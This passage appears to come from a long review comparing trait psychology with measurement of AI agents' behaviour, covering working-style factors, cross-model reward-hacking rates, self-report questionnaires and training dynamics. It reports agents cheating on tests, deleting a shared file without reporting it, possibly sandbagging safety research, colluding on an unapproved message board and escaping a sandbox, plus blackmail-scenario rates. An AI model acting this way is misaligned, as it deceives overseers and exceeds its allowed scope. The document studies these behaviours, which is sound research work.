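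An agent plans more on some tasks than on others, and some harnesses demand a plan, so Zhao and colleagues first removed those effects. They modelled each feature as

$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e$

where $\mu$ is a starting level, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the effects of the kind of task, the harness and the model, and $e$ is whatever remains. They then subtracted the estimated effects of task and harness. The summer-camp researchers had done something similar when they measured each child's aggression from the group's average in the same situation. The adjustment makes it possible to compare models that worked on different tasks, but it also means that the results concern how models differ from one another. They do not show how much the same model's behaviour changes when its task or harness changes.

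Each feature then had to pass three tests. The last column of the table shows how one feature, the share of planning, scored on them.

| Test | Question | Pass mark | Features left of 318 | Share of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Do two random halves of the runs agree about a model on one kind of task? | 0.70 | 179 | 0.96 |
| Cross-task consistency | Do models that show more of the feature on one kind of task also show more on another? | 0.30 | 118 | 0.52 |
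| Discrimination | What share of the variation between runs lies between models? | 0.10 | 79 | 0.24 |

The stability scores are correlations between the two halves of the data, adjusted for their smaller size with the Spearman–Brown formula. For consistency, the researchers correlated the models' average scores on every pair of task types that shared at least four models, then averaged the correlations. The discrimination score corresponds to the between-person share of variance in studies of people's daily behaviour.

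Planning shows why researchers need all three. Its stability is 0.96, so the averages contain very little chance variation, and chance cannot explain why the correlation between different kinds of task is only 0.52. Models must also have planning habits specific to particular tasks. Sixty-one features were stable but failed the consistency test, which makes them candidates for local traits.

Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for consistency at 0.30 because correlations in research on people rarely exceed it. This comparison is too generous to the models, because each model's score is usually an average over many runs, while Mischel's 0.30 ceiling came largely from studies that had not averaged out chance variation. Mischel and Peake's Carleton study is a closer comparison because it used averaged measures of conscientiousness, which correlated at about 0.13. The behavioral features that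 met the threshold in agents range from 0.30 to 0.71, but that range excludes every feature that scored below 0.30, whereas Mischel and Peake's figure includes every measure they took.

Single runs allow a fairer comparison with people. Differences between models account for 11% to 36% of the variation in the 31 surviving features of what agents do. Differences between people account for a similar share of the variation in their momentary states, 18% to 33%. For planning, where the share is 24%, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that two averages of 30 runs from the same mixture of tasks would correlate at about 0.90, close to what Fleeson found when he compared people's averages from different weeks. So by this measure, an agent's average behavior is easy to predict even though its behavior in a single run is hard to predict, as is true of people.

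### Six factors of working style

Many of the 79 surviving features overlap. An agent that plans often also tends to plan after evaluating its results, for example. Zhao and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind measures that rise and fall together. It gave two dimensions for what agents do and four for how they write:

- **Planful** models announce what they will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 score highest, and GPT-5.1 lowest.
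- **Deliberate** models spend much of each step analysing what they have just seen.
- **Talkative** models write in full sentences instead of terse notes, whatever the length.
- **Responsible** models write as if working alongside the reader, with words such as "we", "please" and "thanks".
- **Energetic** models narrate their own checking, with phrases such as "let me check" and "great".
- **Absolutist** models use many negations and words such as "always" and "never". This factor changed most when the researchers left out one kind of task at a time.

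These are mostly traits of style. A planful agent may use its planning to commit fraud, and "responsible" is a misleading name for a habit of saying "we" and "thank you". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores among the lowest models on that trait, yet it never let the trapped executive die. None of the six factors measures whether an agent lies, cheats or harms anyone, so they provide no direct evidence that such conduct is as consistent as style.

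Agents' writing style also seems to carry over from task to task better than their actions do. Of the style features, 48 of 107 passed all three tests, compared with 31 of 211 action features. Unreliable labels may explain some of this gap. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in twice as many steps as the person did. Its labels clearly do distinguish models reliably, but what it labels as planning may not be what a human reader would call planning.

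Scores on the factors also change between model generations. Newer models are more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" (−0.68), so a profile of last year's Claude or GPT may not fit this year's. More planful models also succeed at more tasks (a correlation of 0.38), which Zhao and colleagues take to mean that planning directly helps. It may well help, but newer models are also more capable in other ways, which could produce the same correlation. The factors barely correlate with how models describe themselves on questionnaires.

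### How often agents cheat

The broadest comparison of conduct that matters more to safety is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score or appear to succeed instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan runs 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and averages the share of runs in which each model cheats. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

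*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The scenarios span 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant, and cheating rates differ greatly between models.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
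|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are good evidence that some models cheat more than others across this set of tasks. But an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether cheating is a global trait. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% either if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario or if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than other customers. Because Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, researchers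 can check whether the models that cheat most in one also cheat most in the others, as Hartshorne and May did for schoolchildren.

Comparisons with Gray Swan's other tests give mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order on cheating as on resisting attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant. A model that is harder to trick with a malicious web page may be more likely to cheat, so a single "safety" ranking would hide a difference that customers need to know about.

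AISI looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests it had designed to measure ability. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted as cheating any run in which a model left the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited, and warned that its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of the five models tested, cheating in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%.

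GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are two of the three models that almost never did anything harmful in the blackmail, leak and rescue scenarios, but they did not behave as well in the more routine cybersecurity tests. Avoiding grave harm to people and following the rules of a technical test may be separate tendencies. The models may also have treated the tests as contests in which any way of getting the answer was fair.

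Instructions affect cheating as strongly as they affect blackmail. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases may be due to chance. The type of cheating also changed, from searching the web for published answers to probing the test's own software. Counting only web searches would therefore have overstated how much the strict prompt helped.

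### Lapses confined to one kind of work

An average can also hide the fact that a model behaves differently in one kind of work. Suppose a developer gives an agent matched coding tasks, describing half as safety research and half as research to make models more capable, and the agent does worse work on the safety half without saying so.

This would look like an if–then profile in which the model does less work, and hides that it did less, if the work is safety research. A general lack of ability or effort would be an unlikely explanation, because either should lower the results on both of the matched tasks.

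The model might do poor work on safety research because it does poor work on any task that conflicts with its ethical training. Some safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, might conflict with that training more often than other tasks do. A useful comparison would include unobjectionable safety work, such as tidying the code of a test, and objectionable work unrelated to safety.

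The distinction affects which problems a developer should expect. A model that resists safety research might undermine the work meant to control it. If it instead quietly does less whenever it disapproves, it could also do poor work for a hospital or a law firm.

### Why averages do not predict a rare act

Averaging helps least with the acts that worry developers most, which are serious and rare. Suppose that half of all agents do something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, and the other half once in 10,000. The first group is ten times as dangerous as the second. Yet an agent's actual group correlates at only about 0.02 with whether its next run ends in disaster, because nearly every run in either group passes without incident.

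Separating the two groups by averaging would take a very large number of runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 125 runs (25 scenarios with five runs each) would correlate with averages over another 125 at only about 0.04, compared with about 0.97 for sets of 100,000 runs. An average over 100,000 runs would help a company estimate how many disasters to expect in a year, but not predict which run will produce one. A perfect record in a small test is not very reassuring either, since an agent with no incidents in 125 runs might still have a true incident rate of up to about 3%.

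Testers therefore often measure something more common and treat it as a sign of the rare act. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this inference, with the larger problems arising where the stakes are higher. The inference assumes cross-situational consistency between small offences and grave ones. There is some support for a link. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that research concerns the effects of training on cheating, and does not establish that a model which cheats more in a test such as Gray Swan's is also more likely to do something disastrous. GPT-5.4's record of frequent small offences and almost no grave ones suggests otherwise.

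The calculation above also treats runs as independent, which they are not when agents work together. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. For estimating a rate, this is closer to one event than to 1,200, just as the guards at Stanford count as one observation of a prison.

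Contact between agents can also change how they behave afterwards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. The agents' behaviour was consistent across tasks partly because of what they had seen, so testing each agent alone will underestimate how often a group cheats.

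Investigators of serious incidents therefore work case by case. METR, which evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and was deceptive. In five cases the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs. Nobody can calculate a rate from this list without knowing how many runs went well, but it shows what agents have done and which precautions would have caught them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports another reason not to rely on rates alone. The institute, AISI, warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its frequency stayed the same, because more capable models may find methods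 that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

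## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Observing an agent in hundreds of runs is slow and expensive, while a questionnaire takes minutes. Psychologists relied on questionnaires for the same reason, and Mischel included them in his 1968 critique because their scores rarely correlated above 0.30 with behaviour. Researchers have since given many of the same questionnaires to language models. If the answers predicted behaviour, a developer could screen a model for dishonesty or recklessness before giving it access to anything important.

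A person who agrees with the statement "I am talkative" can think back to last week's parties, but a model ordinarily has no record of its earlier conversations. It can draw only on what it learned in training, which included a great deal of text in which people describe themselves. Its answer may still be accurate if the same training shaped both its behaviour and its self-description, but that has to be tested.

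### Giving a model a personality questionnaire

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two inventories of the Big Five traits, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each prompt contained only one statement, such as "I am the life of the party", so no answer could influence the next. The prompt also included a rating scale and a short self-description for the model to match, such as one by someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. The researchers recorded the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability.

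The researchers needed varied answers to calculate correlations, so they combined 50 self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the scale. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. They then checked whether respondents who scored high on a trait in one inventory also scored high on it in the other.

The result depended mainly on training. For PaLM 62B, a base model trained only to continue text, scores on the two inventories barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.05. A version further trained to follow instructions reached 0.87, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. In the larger instruction-trained models, the scores also correlated with those on 11 other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, simulated respondents with high agreeableness reported less aggression.

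These models had evidently learned which answers go together in people. But the correlations compare characters that one model was playing, so they do not show that GPT-4o itself is more extraverted than some other model. The "aggression" was also measured only by questionnaire answers. The researchers ran one test outside questionnaires, in which they told models to have a trait at a given level and write social media posts. The posts reflected the assigned trait, as we would expect from a model that follows instructions about style.

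A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García cautioned that a chatbot "can tell you that it's very agreeable but behave aggressively" in real tasks.

The self-descriptions are not always stable either. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied more than people's across repeats of a questionnaire, and depended more on how the statements were worded. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found steady scores under neutral conditions but large shifts when the prompt described a place or a life event. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points, out of a maximum of 60. When the same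 model ran inside AutoGen, a harness for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places described. The prompts told the models to take the surroundings into account, so some of the change may be compliance. Even so, a score from a chat window may not hold for an agent built on the same model.

### Comparing the answers with behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then tested their behaviour. In a card game, the models decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, and whether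 that confidence held steady when they reviewed their answers.

About 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, which is more than chance would produce. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, and chance alone would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%, though only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

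Han and colleagues conclude that current training shapes models' outputs more than their dispositions. Their figures for individual models are weak evidence for this, because they come from comparing 27 runs of the same model under slightly different prompts and amounts of randomness. A model that always called itself cautious and always played the card game cautiously would be describing itself accurately, but the runs would show no correlation because neither measure would vary. Instruction training makes this problem worse, because it also made most self-ratings steadier. Comparing repeated runs can show whether small changes in self-description accompany changes in behaviour, but it is likely to miss a stable trait.

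A second experiment avoids the problem by deliberately changing the self-description. The researchers gave the models a persona that was either highly agreeable or highly self-controlled. The models' ratings of themselves moved strongly in the intended direction, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently, and their risk-taking did not change reliably. In the stories based on Milgram's experiment, by contrast, describing the teacher as agreeable changed how soon the teacher stopped. A persona can therefore affect some behaviour, but a tester cannot confirm this by asking the model to describe itself.

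In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option was an action expressing a different one of ten values, such as benevolence, security or power. Ten models and 47 people answered a standard values questionnaire and then chose actions. The correlation between how important respondents said a value was and how often they chose actions expressing it was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

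These figures measure whether the values that a respondent or group rates highest are also the ones it acts on most. They are similar in size to Mischel's ceiling but, unlike it, do not compare respondents with one another. With only ten values, an observed correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the difference between models and people means little.

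More strikingly, every pair of models had almost the same pattern of choices, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. No questionnaire could have predicted differences between these models' choices, because there were almost none. The average pattern for people also correlated at 0.99 with the average for models. Perhaps some of the actions were simply better advice, in which case the choices reflect the quality of the options as much as anybody's values.

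Zhao and colleagues come closest to Mischel's question because they compared models with one another. They correlated the working-style factors they had found in agents' records with the same models' Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. The table shows three pairs in which they considered the factor and the trait similar.

| Factor in agents' behaviour | Self-rated trait | Correlation |
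|---|---|---|
| Energetic | Extraversion | 0.07 |
| Planful | Conscientiousness | 0.12 |
| Responsible | Agreeableness | −0.20 |

None of these is statistically significant, and the largest has the wrong sign. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite a correlation of around 0.30 between self-rated traits and matching behaviour in people. Their significance tests imply a sample of about 65 models. At that sample size, unrelated measures would show correlations averaging about 0.10 in size by chance, so the 0.11 is about what we would expect if questionnaire scores were unrelated to working style.

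The individual pairs are less conclusive. With 65 models, an observed correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.31. At that upper limit, extraversion would predict energetic behaviour about as well as traits predict behaviour in people. The pairs are also only loosely matched. The energetic factor measures whether a model narrates its work cheerfully, whereas extraversion questionnaires ask about being outgoing and sociable. A model could describe its sociability accurately and still not narrate cheerfully while repairing software.

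### When a stated intention predicts behaviour

A questionnaire about broad traits may be the wrong instrument. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours even in people. Questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which traces actions to intentions, ask about one particular action and predict it better. In people, a stated intention correlates at about 0.47 with what they go on to do. So the researchers asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious.

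The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks similar to those in the earlier study. The questionnaire and the task were either in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers when it acted, or in separate conversations with the same settings. The researchers never told a model to behave consistently. The table gives the average correlation between the most relevant questionnaire score and behaviour. The last column shows how closely each model's behaviour in the two arrangements matched under the same settings.

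| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, within the range usually found in people. Under the same conditions, Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07. This is good evidence that the choice of questionnaire matters, and that some earlier attempts to predict behaviour failed partly because they asked about traits too broad for the behaviour being tested.

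The separate conversations are a better guide to deployment, since a developer who questions a model wants to know how it will behave in later conversations with customers. When the conversations were separate, the link between self-description and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. The models still described themselves fairly consistently, but their behaviour changed once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that asking a model about a behaviour can lead it to adopt that behaviour. The questionnaire had acted partly as an instruction, so the correlation of 0.47 did not show an existing tendency.

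The honesty result held up much better. Honesty in this task means having the right amount of confidence in one's answers, so the result does not show that a model can predict whether it would lie to investors. The implicit-bias result also held up, but models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar pattern.

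Overall, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-description and behaviour across conversations. The link for Qwen 235B, from the family that did best in Han's study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas usually made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. For honesty, personas weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38.

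These correlations, too, are within each model, across different settings and different questions about how to act. They show that a specific self-report can sometimes track changes in a model's behaviour, but not that it can rank two models by honesty. The same-conversation results may still be useful within a single run, because an agent that writes down its plan and can still read it later may be more likely to follow it. That would fit the obedience experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 pressed the last button far more often after the software deleted its earlier comments.

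### Replacing statements with choices

In a situational judgement test, the respondent reads about a situation and chooses an action. Employers often use such tests to select staff. A respondent might read that a colleague is spreading lies about them in an office where people dislike conflict, then choose between confronting the colleague and letting it go. On a self-report questionnaire, they might instead rate the statement "I am assertive".

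In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) built 2,357 test scenarios, each with two possible actions, from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Some statements describe situations a chatbot doesn't face, such as confronting a colleague, so the researchers first reworded the statements as advice a model might give. Three people checked each scenario, and ten people from a pool of 550 chose the action they preferred. Each of 25 models then answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions.

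The researchers also asked the models to rate their agreement with the original advice statements. They compared these ratings with the models' choices in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people had agreed, because a clear social norm might otherwise hide a model's own leaning. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

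That contrast is weaker than it seems, because a score of 4 out of 7 on agreement need not correspond to 50% of choices, and people were also divided on these scenarios. A better test is whether models that rate themselves as more impulsive than other models do also give more impulsive advice. The ratings often failed this test too, for all four traits. The scenarios came from the same statements that the models had rated, so it is less likely here than in Zhao's study that the ratings failed because the questionnaire and the behavioural test measured different things.

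The models also answered far more consistently than people. Even in scenarios where people split almost evenly, a model usually gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. Suppose a model recommends the impulsive action in 60% of its answers overall, but gives the same recommendation 95% of the time within any one scenario. About 80% of the variance in its answers is then between scenarios. Repeating one scenario would therefore reveal little about the model's general leaning, but averages over many scenarios did differ between leading models.

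*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much the scenario influenced the answers of models playing police officers. The researchers started from 20 scenarios by psychologists and used a language model to write many variations. Each scenario had six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to a modified Big Five. The officers were invented, with backgrounds based partly on police memoirs and styles such as "Problem Solver" or "Avoider".

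The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance in responses, about ten times the 3.8% accounted for by the average effect of the persona, or the officer's general character. General character makes up about 6% of the variance that remains after removing the scenario's effect on the average officer. By the same reasoning as for children at summer camp, officers' choices in one scenario would correlate with their choices in another at only about 0.06, while their averages over 50 scenarios would correlate with their averages over another 50 at about 0.77.

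The other 57.3% of the variance is harder to interpret. Yost and colleagues argue that it is not random noise, and repeated runs did give almost the same results. Much of it may consist of if–then profiles, but the researchers did not measure these separately. The main results compare characters played by a small model, Gemma 3 4B, so they show that a persona can have stable effects but not how much models differ from one another.

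Self-ratings did better in this study than in most of the others, correlating between 0.25 and 0.35 with the matching traits in the scenarios. Scenario choices still predicted results on other tests better than self-ratings did. For example, agreeableness measured by choices correlated at 0.70 with scores on a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 when measured by self-rating. Huang and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by about 9% but scenario choices by only 2.5%.

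An answer to a situational judgement test is still a statement about what to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models with good scores on tests of moral judgement can act destructively as agents when they face conflicting goals or social pressure. A situational judgement test also presents a decision and lists or implies the options, while an agent halfway through a long task has to notice for itself that there is a decision to make and what the options are. In a written test, most of the seminary students who hurried past the man in the doorway would probably have chosen to help him.

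## What counts as the person when the subject is a language model

Researchers record questionnaire answers, cheating rates and blackmail transcripts under a model's name, although it isn't clear what the name refers to. This question hardly arises with people, because the body separates the person from the situation. Trait theorists and situationists could disagree about why a caller who found a dime in a payphone helped pick up dropped papers, but they agreed that the dime was part of the situation and any kindness belonged to the caller. An AI agent has no such physical boundary, so researchers have to decide where the agent ends and its situation begins.

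Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, recall three occasions when a popular chatbot seemed to change character. xAI changed Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began praising Hitler. OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o's training, and the model became so sycophantic that the company had to fix it. OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the old model back after users complained that the new one was dull and robotic. Users met a different personality each time, but xAI had changed only Grok's instructions, while OpenAI had changed the model's weights in the second case and replaced the model in the third.

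### Weights, persona or whole system

The trained weights are the closest thing a model has to a brain. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a developer who wants to know what training has produced would naturally treat them as the person. If the weights are the person, everything the model reads, including the system prompt, is part of the situation. But weights do nothing until they receive some text, and the same weights can write as very different characters, such as a saint or a murderer.

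Another candidate is the persona, the character that a model presents in a conversation. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the features that a model uses to simulate personas as sitting between its input and the lower-level features that select its words. Users talk to the persona, and it is probably what they mean when they say that a chatbot has a personality. But a user can often replace it just by asking for a different character.

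The third candidate is the whole system, meaning the weights, system prompt and harness together. A company deploys these as a unit, and together they can take actions such as deleting the company's files. The situation is then only what reaches the system from outside, such as customers' emails and web pages. On this view, a company that rewrites its system prompt has in effect replaced one person with another.

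The choice of what counts as the person can change what a result means. In the small independent study of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, an instruction not to endanger people cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9%, while DeepSeek Chat's rate was 72% without the instruction and 74% with it. If the weights are the person, these four rates describe two people in two situations. The average difference between the models accounts for about 14% of the variance among the rates, and the instruction for about 41%. The other 45% comes from the models' different reactions to the instruction. A situationist could cite these figures as evidence that the instruction mattered more than the model.

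If the whole system counts as the person, the same rates describe four people in one situation, because all four systems read the same emails. All of the variance then comes from differences between people, and a trait theorist could cite the same experiment as evidence for traits.

If the persona is the person, whether an instruction changes the person depends on what the instruction does. An employee who is given a new safety rule is still the same employee. But a system prompt that describes the agent as "extremely agreeable" is meant to define the agent's character, and many system prompts mix rules with descriptions of character. It is hard to tell from GPT-4.1's behaviour whether it was playing a gentler character or the same character under orders.

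The purpose of a test usually suggests where to draw the boundary of the subject, although no experiment can show which boundary is correct. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model needs to know about the weights, while a hospital needs to know about the system it will install and should test that system again after changing the prompt.

### Subjects that can be copied and replaced

Wherever a tester draws the boundary, they can restart the subject from the same point. If an agent breaks a promise in 261 of 300 runs, its probability of doing so in that situation is between about 83% and 90%. Nobody could make such an estimate for one of Milgram's teachers. In psychology, a trait score mostly ranks a person against other people, but a tester can measure a model's tendency in one situation without comparing it with other models. The result still covers only that situation, however many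 times the tester restarts the model, whereas Fleeson's participants met a varied sample of situations in an ordinary week.

The population of models is also small. A psychologist can recruit hundreds of unrelated people, but a tester may find only a few dozen leading models, many of them as closely related as those in Anthropic's blackmail study. Suppose 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and results for models from the same developer correlate at 0.6. An average over the 20 is about as precise as an average over seven unrelated models.

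A small population of models matters less to a customer than to a researcher. A hospital choosing among four products does not need to infer anything about models in general, because those four are the whole population. A researcher who wants to know how a training method affects models has a harder problem, because each released model is usually the result of a single training run.

A model trained again in the same way might develop a different character. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it score its own answers. Half of the runs used one wording to ask for the score and half used another. Most of the resulting models were fairly self-consistent, and they included one that wrote about loving the universe, one that wrote as a Party loyalist and one that wrote that its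 own answers deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model reward itself leaves far more room for drift than ordinary training does. But runs with the same wording also differed, which shows that chance alone can lead identical models to develop different characters.

Temporal stability also means something different for a language model. People can change, so it was a real finding that their average behavior stays steady from week to week. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so repeating a test on the same version measures only chance variation.

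For example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, when peralice gave both the same task. If the weights define the individual, these are two individuals, and the difference does not show that either of them improved. They might instead be one individual at two different times if the persona defines the individual, since Anthropic aims to give its Claude models the same character. A customer with a year of records on the old version has evidence about a related model rather than the new one. Those records may well be useful, but only as far as successive versions resemble each other, which also has to be tested.

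### How training produces general tendencies

Human character also has causes, but developers can study the causes of a model's character in ways that are impossible with a child. They can save copies of the model throughout training, or train it again with one thing changed. Much of the relevant research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

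In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more common. They predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments (kinds of task, each with its own way of scoring). One such strategy is to find out what the grader rewards and do that.

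Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests, in an argument resembling one from natural selection, that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances. For example, a habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward everywhere, whereas a trick for passing one set of coding tests earns reward only on those tests.

Some invented numbers show how much variety in training environments could matter. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy earns reward makes it 1% more common relative to strategies that earned none. Suppose also that the general habit starts out 1,000 times rarer than any local trick. With two environments, each trick earns reward in 500 rounds and the general habit in all 1,000. The habit gains on each trick by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, but remains about seven times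 rarer. With ten environments, each trick earns reward in only 100 rounds, so the habit gains by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,750, and ends up nearly eight times as common as any trick.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a more careful toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Both calculations depend on the general habit carrying over fully from one environment to the next, which may not happen in real models. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can instead train a model to use different strategies for different problems, selecting from strategies already present in its earlier training data. A model trained this way could end up with many local traits, each triggered by a particular kind of problem.

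How far a tendency spreads may also depend on which features stand out to the agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how their behaviour generalised. A developer who rewards honesty in medical conversations might therefore produce general honesty or only a habit triggered by medical vocabulary.

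Varied training does not necessarily favour reward-seeking over better tendencies. OpenAI reports that when it trained models on beneficial behaviour, they also improved in domains not used in training, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. It also cites research on the reverse effect, called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated settings. Both results suggest that training can produce tendencies, good or bad, that are broader than the behaviour it rewarded.

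### Measuring reward-seeking

When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to raise its capabilities and included no safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

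The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy stated that the grader rewarded one way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

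grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the same style when the grader prefers its opposite)

With only one copy, a style might have increased just because the documents mentioned it. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as false or as a test.

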